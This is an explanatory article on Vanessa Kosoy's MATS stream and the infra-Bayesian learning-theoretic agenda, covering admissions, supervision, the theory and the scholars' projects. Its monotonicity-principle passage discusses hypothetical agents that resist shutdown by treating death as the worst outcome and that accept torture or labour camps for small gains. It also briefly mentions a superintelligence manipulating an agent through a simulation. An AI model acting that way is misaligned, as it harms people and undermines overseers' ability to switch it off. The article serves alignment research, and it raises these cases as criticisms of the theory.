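# Vanessa Kosoy's MATS Stream on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda and Infra-Bayesianism

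## What the stream was and how scholars got in

Vanessa Kosoy works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24 she mentored scholars through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for some months. MATS divides each cohort into streams, which it describes on its *Summer 2026* page as sets of scholars and mentors with a shared research agenda. Kosoy's stream was for people who wanted to work on her learning-theoretic agenda.

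### Kosoy and her agenda

Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and came to alignment from the software industry. In a 2023 interview she told Petillo that she had spent years in algorithm engineering, mostly computer vision, before she came across papers on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. She began doing research in her free time and posting it on the forum LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, then started paying her, and support from the Long-Term Future Fund let her do research full time. MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy* profile now lists her as research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and as a PhD student at the Technion.

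Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. Humans are agents in this sense. The agenda is an attempt to turn that informal description into a formal definition and to work out what follows from it, for agents with limited computing power.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy gives three reasons why alignment needs such a theory. First, she hopes it would let researchers build a model in which they can prove that a design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do. The proof alone would not make a real system safe, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday, but it would reduce the problem to checking the model's assumptions. Second, she thinks that experiments alone extrapolate badly, because behaviour may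 change abruptly at a scale nobody has measured yet, and nobody would predict the change without a theory. Third, she expects a theory to improve even informal reasoning, much as the concepts of heat and entropy help an engineer who never does the calculation.

People often ask Kosoy what a particular subproblem has to do with alignment. She answers that if we don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AIs, and an AI with it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and unexplained phenomena tend to make us miss. She concludes that every basic question about agency is relevant. Her argument assumes that trial and error cannot hit the target, which someone who favours the experimental approach would deny.

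Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be multiple decades away, while MIRI had moved towards policy work because its people thought there was no time left to develop a theory. In her own essay of that year, she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time, which is why she was interested in recruits. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme doesn't help much. Kosoy disagreed, at least about her own programme, which she said had plenty of well-posed problems that people could work on in parallel.

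### The classical learning set-up

The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight and acts to maximise its expected reward. Kosoy objects that no computer can run AIXI, that it has no guarantees for any particular world, that it can only value its own observations, that it describes the universe from its own point of view, and that it doesn't help identify which real systems are agents. Explaining what a guarantee would look like requires some learning theory.

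Matolcsi explains the basic setup clearly in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written during a MATS scholarship. An agent repeatedly picks an action and then receives an observation. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a set of candidates, called its *hypothesis class*. A Bayesian agent also has a *prior*, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence.

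Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines. One pays a coin on 70% of pulls and the other on 40%, and the two hypotheses differ only in which machine is the good one. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

$$R(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\mu)-V(\pi,\mu),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. Someone who knew the answer would win 700 coins on average in 1,000 pulls. A gambler who tries each machine 50 times and then sticks with the better-looking one gives up 0.3 coins on each of 50 pulls, so the regret is about 15 coins (the chance of picking the wrong machine after that much testing is around one in a thousand). Over 10,000 pulls the regret is still under 20 coins, so the loss per pull has become tiny.

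A class of environments is *learnable* if there are policies whose regret, suitably averaged over the agent's lifetime, goes to zero in every environment of the class as the agent cares increasingly about the distant future. Matolcsi shows that slot-machine environments ("bandits") always form a learnable class. An agent can learn them by playing whatever has done best so far and trying the alternatives less and less often. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior will also learn any countable learnable class, provided the prior gives every hypothesis a nonzero probability.

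Not every class is learnable. If the first move *A* leads to heaven for ever and *B* to hell in one world, and the reverse is true in another, no policy does well in both. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes traps, and usually assume there aren't any. Even without traps, learning can be slow, as in Kosoy's example of an agent that has to guess a password. A 20-bit password takes only about 20 bits to describe but around half a million attempts on average to guess, so one can't expect a regret bound that grows only modestly with the complexity of the world.

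The difficulty that matters most for this stream is that all these guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction written partly at CORAL, illustrates what happens when this assumption fails. An observer believes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the observer's forecast settles at 1/2, which is wrong about the mechanism but tolerable. If they instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecasts never improve. At the end of each long run, the observer gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear at all in the next run.

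The problem can be worse for an agent that has to act. Matolcsi imagines two actions, one of which always has a higher loss than the other. The policy is to take the worse action as long as the observations go 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the better one at the first deviation. If the world is a bandit, twenty perfectly alternating observations have a probability of at most about one in a million, so this policy has very low regret on the entire class. In a world that really does alternate, it takes the worse action for ever. Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it's unclear why anyone would end up with that policy, but it shows that low regret inside the class doesn't imply sensible behaviour outside it.

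Kosoy thinks realizability is more or less always false for an agent in the real world. The world is bigger than the agent and contains it, along with other agents that may be modelling it. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never finishes. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls the realizable setting "usually only a toy model".

One reader of Gelb's post doubted that a learner needs to be able to simulate the truth. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points that are all joined to each other) or the size of the largest independent set (points none of which are joined). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner who can choose the graph can tell which function it is by asking about one with every point joined to every other. The answer is the number of points if the function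 measures cliques, and 1 if it measures independent sets. Someone replied under the post that this is true but mostly immaterial, because nobody is going to write down a feasibly learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems to me a sound defence of the problem's importance, though the objection does show that something can be too complex to simulate and still be possible to learn.

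### Two winters

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the first of the two cohorts in October 2022 and listed Kosoy as a mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was still running the fellowship then. It planned six weeks of part-time online training from early November, followed by two months of full-time work in Berkeley, California, with a possible extension. The cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to *Kay Kozaronek*, a MATS profile of one of its alumni.

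Kosoy joined the second cohort at the last moment, for logistical reasons. Her name is missing from the supposedly final list of mentors in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, but MATS later counted her among its seven returning mentors that winter. She had been planning an internship in Israel for people interested in the agenda, but the war put that on hold, and she suggested that they apply to MATS instead. The cohort had 63 scholars, and its main research phase ran from January to March 2024.

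The label "Winter 2022" refers to the first cohort, while "Winter 2023" and "Winter 2024" both seem to refer to the second. The lectures Kosoy recorded for her "Winter 2024" scholars went online in October 2024, too early for a cohort in the following winter.

There may have been a third cohort. In a comment she wrote on her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* after the lectures came out, Kosoy says, in the present tense, that she keeps using the list with her MATS scholars. But Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, refers to her MATS scholars "in the past", and there is no record of a third cohort under her.

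There is also no public count of her scholars in either winter. The same 2025 post links to five of their projects as examples, which suggests a handful of people, but some scholars may have shared a project or done more than one, so I wouldn't give a number.

### Getting in

Kosoy's ideal candidates for the second cohort, according to MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, had already done mathematical research. They had proved difficult original theorems, made vague ideas rigorous, and used the literature to fill gaps in their knowledge on their own. They needed a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis, and knowledge of fields such as computational complexity, game theory and category theory was a bonus. They also had to be able to write mathematics in a crisp academic style. The requirements did not include machine-learning engineering,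 which many other MATS mentors looked for.

Applicants then had to solve a set of mathematical problems. After the deadline, someone who had looked at the problems asked Kosoy how she had meant people to approach them. They saw tedious proofs for the first and third that gave little generalisable insight, had no method for the second, and wondered what knowledge or skill the test was meant to check. The question was fair, because such a test can show that someone can prove things, but it is less obvious that it identifies people who can find the right definition for a half-formed idea, which Kosoy also wanted.

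MATS generally had reason to use hard tests, because mentors' time was the scarcest resource and it preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. About 15% of the 429 applicants got into the second cohort's research phase. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, but MATS did not say which rate was Kosoy's.

Some years earlier, Kosoy had offered mentorship on her own, at about four hours a week. Sixteen people wrote to her and she accepted three, all of whom dropped out within months. She wasn't sure whether she was a poor mentor, had chosen the wrong people, had no suitable applicants, or was just unlucky.

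The *Agent Foundations* page also linked, under its description of the agenda, to "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" by Matolcsi, the former scholar whose account of regret appears above. Applicants could therefore read a former participant's criticisms before committing a winter to the subject.

### Supervision, and Appel's part

Scholars had a one-hour group video call with Kosoy each week. Between calls they could write to her in a shared Slack workspace, where she usually answered within a day or two and sometimes chatted live if time zones allowed. She also gave detailed comments on drafts. The median scholar across the whole second cohort reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, but that figure may include messages, so Kosoy's scholars didn't necessarily get less. The arrangement suits people who can work alone on a proof for days, which is presumably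 part of why the entry requirements were so demanding. MATS staff offered scholars help with planning and productivity.

In 2021, the host of the podcast AXRP introduced infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's framework for learning without realizability, as joint work with Alex Appel, her colleague at CORAL, who posts as Diffractor. The reading list includes a paper the two wrote in 2016, and Kosoy credits Diffractor as first author of a more recent paper, "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making".

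There is no record of Appel supervising any of the MATS scholars. The nearest thing to evidence that Appel taught them is *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022). Appel wrote this set of exercises because readers found the original posts formidable, and because people don't learn to use mathematics just by reading about it. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen then added proof sketches, definitions and commentary "as part of a SERI project". SERI, a Stanford initiative, ran MATS at the time, but the exercises came out on 1 September 2022, two months before Kosoy's first documented stream began, and Appel's introduction to them does not mention MATS. Kosoy's scholars could still have used them.

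## The theory scholars had to learn

### Why a small agent can't hold the true hypothesis

An agent can only use a hypothesis if it can compute the hypothesis's predictions, so every hypothesis it considers must require less computation than the agent itself. That rules out an exact description of any world that contains the agent. Gelb calls this irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. It also affects an agent that wants to modify itself, since predicting the result exactly would require a complete model of itself. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all easy to compute has in effect assigned probability one to the claim that the world is easy to compute, and no evidence can lower that probability.

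An agent that fails to model part of the world may also fail to learn about the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview with AXRP host Daniel Filan, Kosoy describes a sequence of bits in which the even ones follow a regular pattern and the odd ones do something that no hypothesis captures. The agent may then fail to learn the pattern in the even bits too. Each of its hypotheses has to give probabilities for every bit, so one with the right rule for the even bits can lose out to one that happens to fit the odd bits better.

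What one would like is a hypothesis that commits itself on the even bits and makes no claim about the others.

### Credal sets and the decision rule

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them, and closed means the set includes its limits. The hypothesis about the even bits becomes the set of all distributions in which the even bits follow the pattern, whatever the odd ones do. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about the odd bits, which means it doesn't assign probabilities to them.

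Decision theorists and economists were using credal sets long before Kosoy and Appel brought them into the theory of learning agents. An infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a credal set (or something slightly more general). It chooses the policy

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P\in C_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U],$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $i$, $C_i(\pi)$ is the set of distributions over histories which that hypothesis allows if the agent follows $\pi$, and $U$ is the total reward. Within each hypothesis the agent looks at the worst case, as if an adversary (usually nicknamed Murphy) picked the distribution. Across hypotheses it takes an average, as any Bayesian would.

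If the true environment is anywhere in a hypothesis's credal set, the policy's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the minimum for that hypothesis. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution and the agent would again rely on it being the right one.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere in [0.4, 0.7], and a correct bet pays 1. Betting on heads guarantees an expected 0.4, and betting on tails guarantees 0.3. Picking a bet at random with equal probability guarantees 0.5 whatever the coin's bias, so an agent with only this hypothesis should randomise. Now suppose a second hypothesis, that the chance of heads is exactly 0.9, gets half of the prior.

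| Policy | Worst case, chance in [0.4, 0.7] | Chance exactly 0.9 | Score with half the prior on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Bet on tails | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The agent now bets on heads, although the worst case of the first hypothesis hasn't changed. It prefers heads to the random choice as soon as the second hypothesis has more than a fifth of the prior. If a single credal set instead contained every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.9, betting on heads would guarantee only 0.4 and the agent would keep randomising. So the agent's choice can depend on which uncertainties go into the prior and which go inside a hypothesis.

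A discussion under the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* makes the same point with an agent playing slot machines. The agent puts 95% of its prior on the game working as normal and 5% on "anything could happen", including a meteor killing it. The second hypothesis gives every action the same very low score, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent plays as usual. If the meteor were a Knightian possibility inside its only hypothesis, the agent would spend its time saying goodbye.

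The random choice in the coin example is worth 0.5 only if the coin can't react to the random device. The *Introduction* avoids this assumption by restricting the agent to deterministic policies and treating any random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or an opponent might read it.

### Updating without regretting it

Much of the difficult mathematics comes from asking what the agent should believe after an observation. The *Introduction* uses two environments in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls out "heads" or "tails". In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for calling the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

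Calling "tails" after tails is clearly right. After heads, both calls look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Before the flip, though, the plan to call "tails" after heads had the better worst case. It is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while the plan to call "heads" after heads is worth 1 in the first and only 0.25 in the second. An agent that forgets these values on seeing heads may abandon its best plan.

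To fix this, the agent remembers, for each distribution in the set, how much expected reward it would have collected in the branches that didn't happen. A hypothesis then becomes a set of measures, each with a number attached, instead of just a set of probability distributions. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained an equivalent update rule in different mathematical language. She and Appel added the language of these measures, the link to regret bounds, and the application to problems with predictors.

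### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

Gelb uses a betting game to illustrate the trouble with predictors. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. A Bayesian who thinks the bet can't influence the answer sees a slightly favourable gamble and accepts. But the player has the right answer to both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that the player will get wrong, so the average loss is 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian player can use a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Betting then has a negative expected value in the worst case, so the player declines.

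In Newcomb's problem, Omega puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave behind a second box containing a thousand. The original infra-Bayesian treatment has one environment for each possible prediction and adds the "Nirvana trick", which gives an agent enormous or infinite reward for acting contrary to the prediction. Murphy, who wants the reward to be low, therefore never chooses an environment with a wrong prediction, and the agent does best by taking only the closed box. One critic objected that this assumes the answer, since one could simply cross out the cases with wrong predictions. Kosoy answered that newer versions of the theory don't need Nirvana and just give those cases no probability, which is more or less what the critic proposed. Her main reply was that an ordinary reinforcement learner, put into an arbitrary repeated game of this kind,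 can fail to converge to the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably converges, provided that nothing depends on what it would do in situations that can never arise. She doubts that any learner could succeed without that condition, because learning requires dropping a hypothesis once something happens that the hypothesis rules out. The critic expected more of a learning agent and wasn't persuaded.

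### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In the theory so far, the agent is separate from its environment, receiving observations and taking actions. Kosoy and Appel try to remove this separation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021).

Kosoy and Appel object that an agent such as AIXI favours simple hypotheses about its own observations. The simple laws that physicists find describe particles and fields, and they don't tell a robot what its camera will record. To predict that, the robot also needs a *bridge rule*, which locates it in the universe and translates physical states into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do, so the correct hypothesis is no longer simple and the agent's preference for simplicity counts against it.

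If someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black, the agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant then changes. This exception adds few bits to the hypothesis because "all pixels black" is short to describe in terms of the agent's observations, though it would be absurdly contrived in terms of particles. Kosoy and Appel also worry that a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could manipulate the agent. It could simulate the agent's surroundings with a deliberately simple bridge rule, so that the agent becomes convinced it is in a simulation and does what the simulator wants.

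A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside. Each is a joint belief about the physical world and what every program would output. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs that code, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

This requires a definition of "running". For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the test is to compare what the physical world would be like in each case. The universe is running the program if the two worlds look different, and there is no reason to think so if they look the same. If they are probability distributions that partly overlap, the overlap limits how likely it is that the program isn't running. Kosoy's example for Filan was an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent asks whether the world would look different depending on which hand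 its program raised when it saw a red room. The *bridge transform* is the function that applies this test to a whole hypothesis.

The agent's values are also about computations. One hypothesis may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields, so values defined on physical objects might stop making sense when the agent changes its mind about physics. The set of programs stays the same whichever hypothesis the agent believes. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips therefore wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world with many paperclips.

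It follows that a simulation of something is worth as much as the thing itself, and that a second identical copy adds no value. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies, but it is unclear whether a single server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors runs one or two. Anyone who thinks that two people suffering identically is worse than one will disagree with this part of the theory.

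### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because whatever description of the universe the agent has, the program may be running at a finer level. For all the agent knows, something below quantum fields encodes a great many suffering people.

Suppose a program adds $v$ to the agent's reward if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, and that all the agent knows under a given policy is that it runs with a probability $q$ between $p$ and 1. The worst case is

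$$\min_{q\in[p,1]} qv=\begin{cases}pv & \text{if } v\ge 0,\\ v & \text{if } v<0.\end{cases}$$

The agent can improve a good program's score by raising $p$. A bad program's score is $v$ under every policy, so the program doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. Under this *monotonicity principle*, a physicalist agent can want a computation to run but can't want to prevent one. Kosoy and Appel point out that if such an agent cares only about its own experiences, it must treat death as the worst possible outcome, which is undesirable in a machine that people may want to switch off.

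Matolcsi objects that the agent would agree to torture someone for a hundred years so that a child could have an ice cream, because it would count the ice cream as a gain but not the torture as a loss. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi (2023) argues that the problem also arises outside physicalism. An agent that assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed will assume that the insides of quarks are already full of tortured people. If a thousand identical tortures are less than a thousand times as bad as one, adding another makes almost no difference. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. That seems right, since a hypothesis that limited how much suffering the universe contains would give the agent a reason not to add to it. But physicalism does assume that anything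 could be simulated somewhere. This assumption gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when the agent moves to a finer description, and Kosoy conjectures that learning depends on those properties.

She also has a reply based on opportunity cost. The universe within reach is probably finite, so the agent can't use the same resources for both torment and happy lives, which do count. Kosoy and Appel had expected the results to be close to what people want in most cases. They named two exceptions: a choice between destroying everything and a future even worse than that, and a compromise among several users in which the AI builds Alice a separate world that contains atrocities against Bob. Matolcsi objected with the example of an agent that puts Earth's population in labour camps because this slightly speeds up its expansion into space. Opportunity cost gives the agent a reason to avoid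 pointless torment, but not torment that helps it get something else. Kosoy has said she is proposing only to investigate these assumptions, not to build a powerful AI on them.

### A repair, and what it may cost

Kosoy and Appel's favourite response in 2021 was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also mentioned an easy way to avoid the principle, which was to rank possibilities higher the fewer programs they have running, then keep only the maximal points of the bridge transform and their mixtures. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

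*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025, with mathematics by Kosoy) develops a version of that solution. The original transform allows every account of what is running that is consistent with the hypothesis, including the one on which everything runs. The new "conservative" transform uses the accounts on which as little as possible runs. The agent can therefore conclude that a program isn't running, and can give programs negative value.

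Ogren's post also gives a small example of what is lost. The example has one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible state of the physical world. An agent that knows nothing about how the program and the physical world are related concludes from the conservative transform that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. Extra information should narrow down the possibilities, but here it adds one that the agent had ruled out.

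Whether this matters depends on a theory of learning for physicalist agents, which doesn't exist yet. Ogren treats monotonicity as resolved and calls the missing learning theory the largest remaining gap. Such a theory would need a definition of regret under which a physicalist agent can learn, and proofs that the regret is small. Without those, Kosoy and Appel's worry from 2021 is still open. The repair to monotonicity came more than a year after the second MATS cohort's research phase, so scholars in both winters had to work with the monotonic theory.

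### What to read now

The first cohort could learn from the 2020 sequence, the exercises by Appel and colleagues, and some shorter explanations such as Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022). After about three months on the theory, Matolcsi still didn't claim to understand it in detail and struggled with even the simplest toy calculation in physicalism. Matolcsi also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the sequence.

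The 2020 *Introduction* now opens with a note recommending that beginners start with Gelb's series "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism" instead. The *Introduction* uses obsolete notation and wasn't written for teaching, though the sequence has some results that aren't available anywhere else. Beginners can also start with Kosoy's 2024 video lectures.

Gelb's series begins with the case against realizability, then returns to the classical theory in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). The post introduces policies and discounted losses through a bird that chooses among three levers, which release seeds with different probabilities. It then defines regret for environments in general, illustrates traps with a choice between heaven and hell, and proves that a best policy exists. The set of policies is compact and the expected loss is continuous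 on it, so the loss reaches a minimum. Proofs like this are one reason Kosoy asked applicants to know general topology. The next post covers credal sets and what an infra-Bayesian agent can learn, and a later one covers Newcomb's problem.

Ogren's post is a sensible place to start on physicalism, since it doesn't assume knowledge of the 2021 article and makes much of it obsolete. The 2021 article is still the source for the full definition of a physicalist agent and most of the theorems about the original bridge transform. Sign conventions differ between the old and new texts. Agents maximise reward in the 2020 posts but minimise loss in the physicalism article and in Gelb's and Ogren's work, so in those later texts the worst case is a maximum and many objects have names beginning with "ultra" instead of "infra".

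## Choosing a project and carrying it out

Most of the documented projects started from an idea that Kosoy already had. She described the usual arrangement in 2025, while advertising a mentorship programme that didn't run. Participants pick a topic from her list and work alone or in a group. The topic is typically an idea that exists only in outline, and the participant writes it up for the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, in more detail or more rigorously than anyone has before. The participant may also have to prove basic results that later work will need. Kosoy expected the programme's projects to be about as complex as the ones her MATS scholars had done.

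Kosoy added example topics after a prospective applicant asked to see some before committing to the test. The examples included string machines, an infinitary version of the bridge transform, the learnability of decision rules for credal sets, and selection theorems, which concern the kinds of algorithm that a process such as training is likely to select.

A scholar who takes on an unfinished idea may find that it can't be finished the way its inventor hoped. The first two projects below are from the winter of 2022–23, and the third is from the following winter. All three deal with the same gap in the theory, the question of what hypotheses an agent should have.

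### Testing the guarantees

Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* is the closest of the three to plain exposition. Its theorems come from the literature and from Kosoy, and Matolcsi adds a series of examples that test how much the infra-Bayesian theorems guarantee.

The main classical theorem concerns partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the world is in one of several hidden states, the agent's action affects the next state, and the agent sees only an observation. According to the theorem, an agent can learn any class of POMDPs that have finitely many states and are "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. This condition excludes traps. Kosoy proved the same theorem for hypotheses in which Murphy picks the next state's probabilities from a credal set, provided that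 the agent can still get from any state to any other whatever Murphy picks.

The slot-machine result also has an infra-Bayesian version, in which each action has a fixed credal set of possible outcomes. The same learning strategy works. Murphy may make a bad action look good for a while, but the agent keeps playing that action only while its average loss is no higher than what the best action guarantees.

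So the two theories need similar assumptions about traps. The advantage of infra-Bayesianism is that it needs only a correct partial description of the environment, but this does not establish how good the guaranteed result is.

The agent described earlier takes the worse of two actions for as long as its observations alternate. In this example, a bad observation adds 10 to the agent's loss, and the worse action adds 1 more than the better one. If a hypothesis allows Murphy to produce a bad observation every time, Murphy can make the agent lose at least 10 per turn. Alternating good and bad observations to trigger the mistake would make it lose only 5 + 1 = 6 per turn on average, so Murphy has no reason to do that. If the hypothesis doesn't give Murphy that much control, a long alternation is very unlikely. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis of this kind. In a world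 that really does alternate, it still takes the worse action forever and loses 6 per turn, which satisfies the guarantee because it is less than 10, though a sensible agent would lose only 5.

A more detailed hypothesis can rule out this sort of mistake. Matolcsi's example is a world where the bad observations come at exactly the square-free positions, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, which aren't divisible by any square above 1. A classical agent whose hypotheses are finite-state POMDPs considers such a long sequence almost impossible, so its policy can act foolishly there and add almost nothing to its regret. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 is good, with the rest left to Murphy.

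With the same losses as before, Murphy can make two thirds of the observations bad, which gives a sensible agent a loss of about 6.67 per turn. The square-free sequence has bad observations at only about 61% of positions, but if it triggers the agent's mistake, Murphy can use it to raise the loss to about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. The foolish policy's regret therefore never falls below 0.4 per turn, so an agent that learns the class can't follow it. Such an agent avoids the mistake on this sequence even though none of its hypotheses fully describes the sequence.

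But the description has to be close enough. If the agent only knew about the multiples of 4, Murphy could make it lose 7.5 per turn by making everything else bad, and there would again be no reason to trigger the mistake. Matolcsi concludes that the agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, and doubts that theory can settle which classes are both detailed enough and small enough for a realistic agent. Kosoy replied that it is natural to assume a rich and tractable prior exists. In deep learning, simple algorithms can work across many domains, and she expects there to be a mathematical reason for that. This is a reasonable hope, but not a proof that any particular prior is rich and tractable.

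Kosoy and Matolcsi also disagreed about Matolcsi's example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent expects everything it can't model to go as badly as possible. If enough good things happen that it can't explain, such as the rain stopping or a coin turning up in its pocket, it is already doing better than the worst case, so none of its hypotheses gives it a reason not to touch the stove again. Kosoy said that touching it would just be exploration, which any learner needs. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already finished exploring the stove.

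Kosoy then suggested a stronger requirement than low regret, namely that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. She withdrew it in a later comment because a rough hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never quite learns that the stove always burns, since touching it might still have some good effect elsewhere.

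One proposed solution was to add hypotheses which say that the stove burns and that the average loss from everything else is below some bound. Matolcsi objected that the average needs a time frame. If it is a fixed number of turns, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis changes with the lifespan. For example, a hypothesis might say that a stove can burn the agent only for half the agent's life and will then turn things to gold. The agent would have to spend half its life being burned to find out, so it can't learn this with negligible loss.

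It is also unclear how much of the gain is specific to infra-Bayesianism. Matolcsi points out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that favours simple computable explanations, can handle one version of the sequence in which only the even bits follow a simple pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that it learns the even bits if they are always 1, whatever the odd bits are. They left open what happens if the even bits are only usually 1. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so this doesn't solve the problem for a real agent, but it suggests that a good prior can account for some of the gain. With a contrived prior, however, both kinds of agent can waste much of their lives on false promises of a future reward, such as the Morse code messages in Matolcsi's example.

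Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are currently "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. The project could reach a clear answer partly because the definitions and main theorems already existed.

### A language for hypotheses

A simplicity prior needs a way to measure simplicity. AIXI uses the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis, and an infra-Bayesian version would need something similar for credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, another SERI MATS project, tries to develop a logical language for this, based on a sketch by Kosoy. The weight of a hypothesis would then fall as its description gets longer, for example by half for every extra bit.

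In this language, a statement about a set of possibilities stands for a belief about them, represented as a slightly generalised credal set. "And" keeps the distributions that two beliefs share. "Or" includes every distribution in either belief, along with all mixtures of them. This makes the logic rather weak. The belief that a coin is fair contradicts both "it always lands heads" and "it always lands tails", but it is compatible with "it always lands heads or it always lands tails", because a fair coin is an equal mixture of the two.

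The scholars wanted a higher-order logic, in which one can also make statements about statements. This would let the language treat a belief as an object and, for instance, apply a general rule that assigns a belief to every state. To give such a language meaning, one has to assign a space to every type of object and a map between spaces to every operation. The maps have to be consistent, so that translating a belief in two steps gives the same result as translating it in one. The natural choice was continuous maps between compact spaces.

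This fails because "and" isn't continuous. For every $n$, the belief that some quantity is exactly $1/n$ contradicts the belief that it is exactly 0. But as $n$ grows, the first belief approaches the second, and in the limit they agree. A tiny change in a belief can therefore turn a contradiction into a consistent statement.

The scholars tried several repairs:

- They allowed discontinuous maps, either in general or only of certain well-behaved kinds. Translating in two steps could then give a different result from translating in one.
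- They widened each belief so that it also gave some weight to nearby possibilities, which made "and" continuous. But they also needed every operation to keep distances between beliefs from growing, and "and" broke that rule.
- They considered letting distances grow by some factor. If one step can double a distance, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024, so no fixed limit survives repeated use. Without a fixed limit, the two-step problem came back.

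They found no version that worked, and they couldn't tell whether the obstacle was technical or a sign of a deeper problem. Kosoy's sketch had already mentioned the lack of continuity, so the problem was known when they took it on, but it might not have had a solution. The post at least gives explicit counterexamples, so others can avoid trying the same repairs.

The logic does work if restricted to finite sets and first-order statements, which can't be about other statements, because a finite set doesn't have distinct points that get closer and closer together. But the space of beliefs about even two states is infinite, so the problem returns when the logic has to cover beliefs about beliefs.

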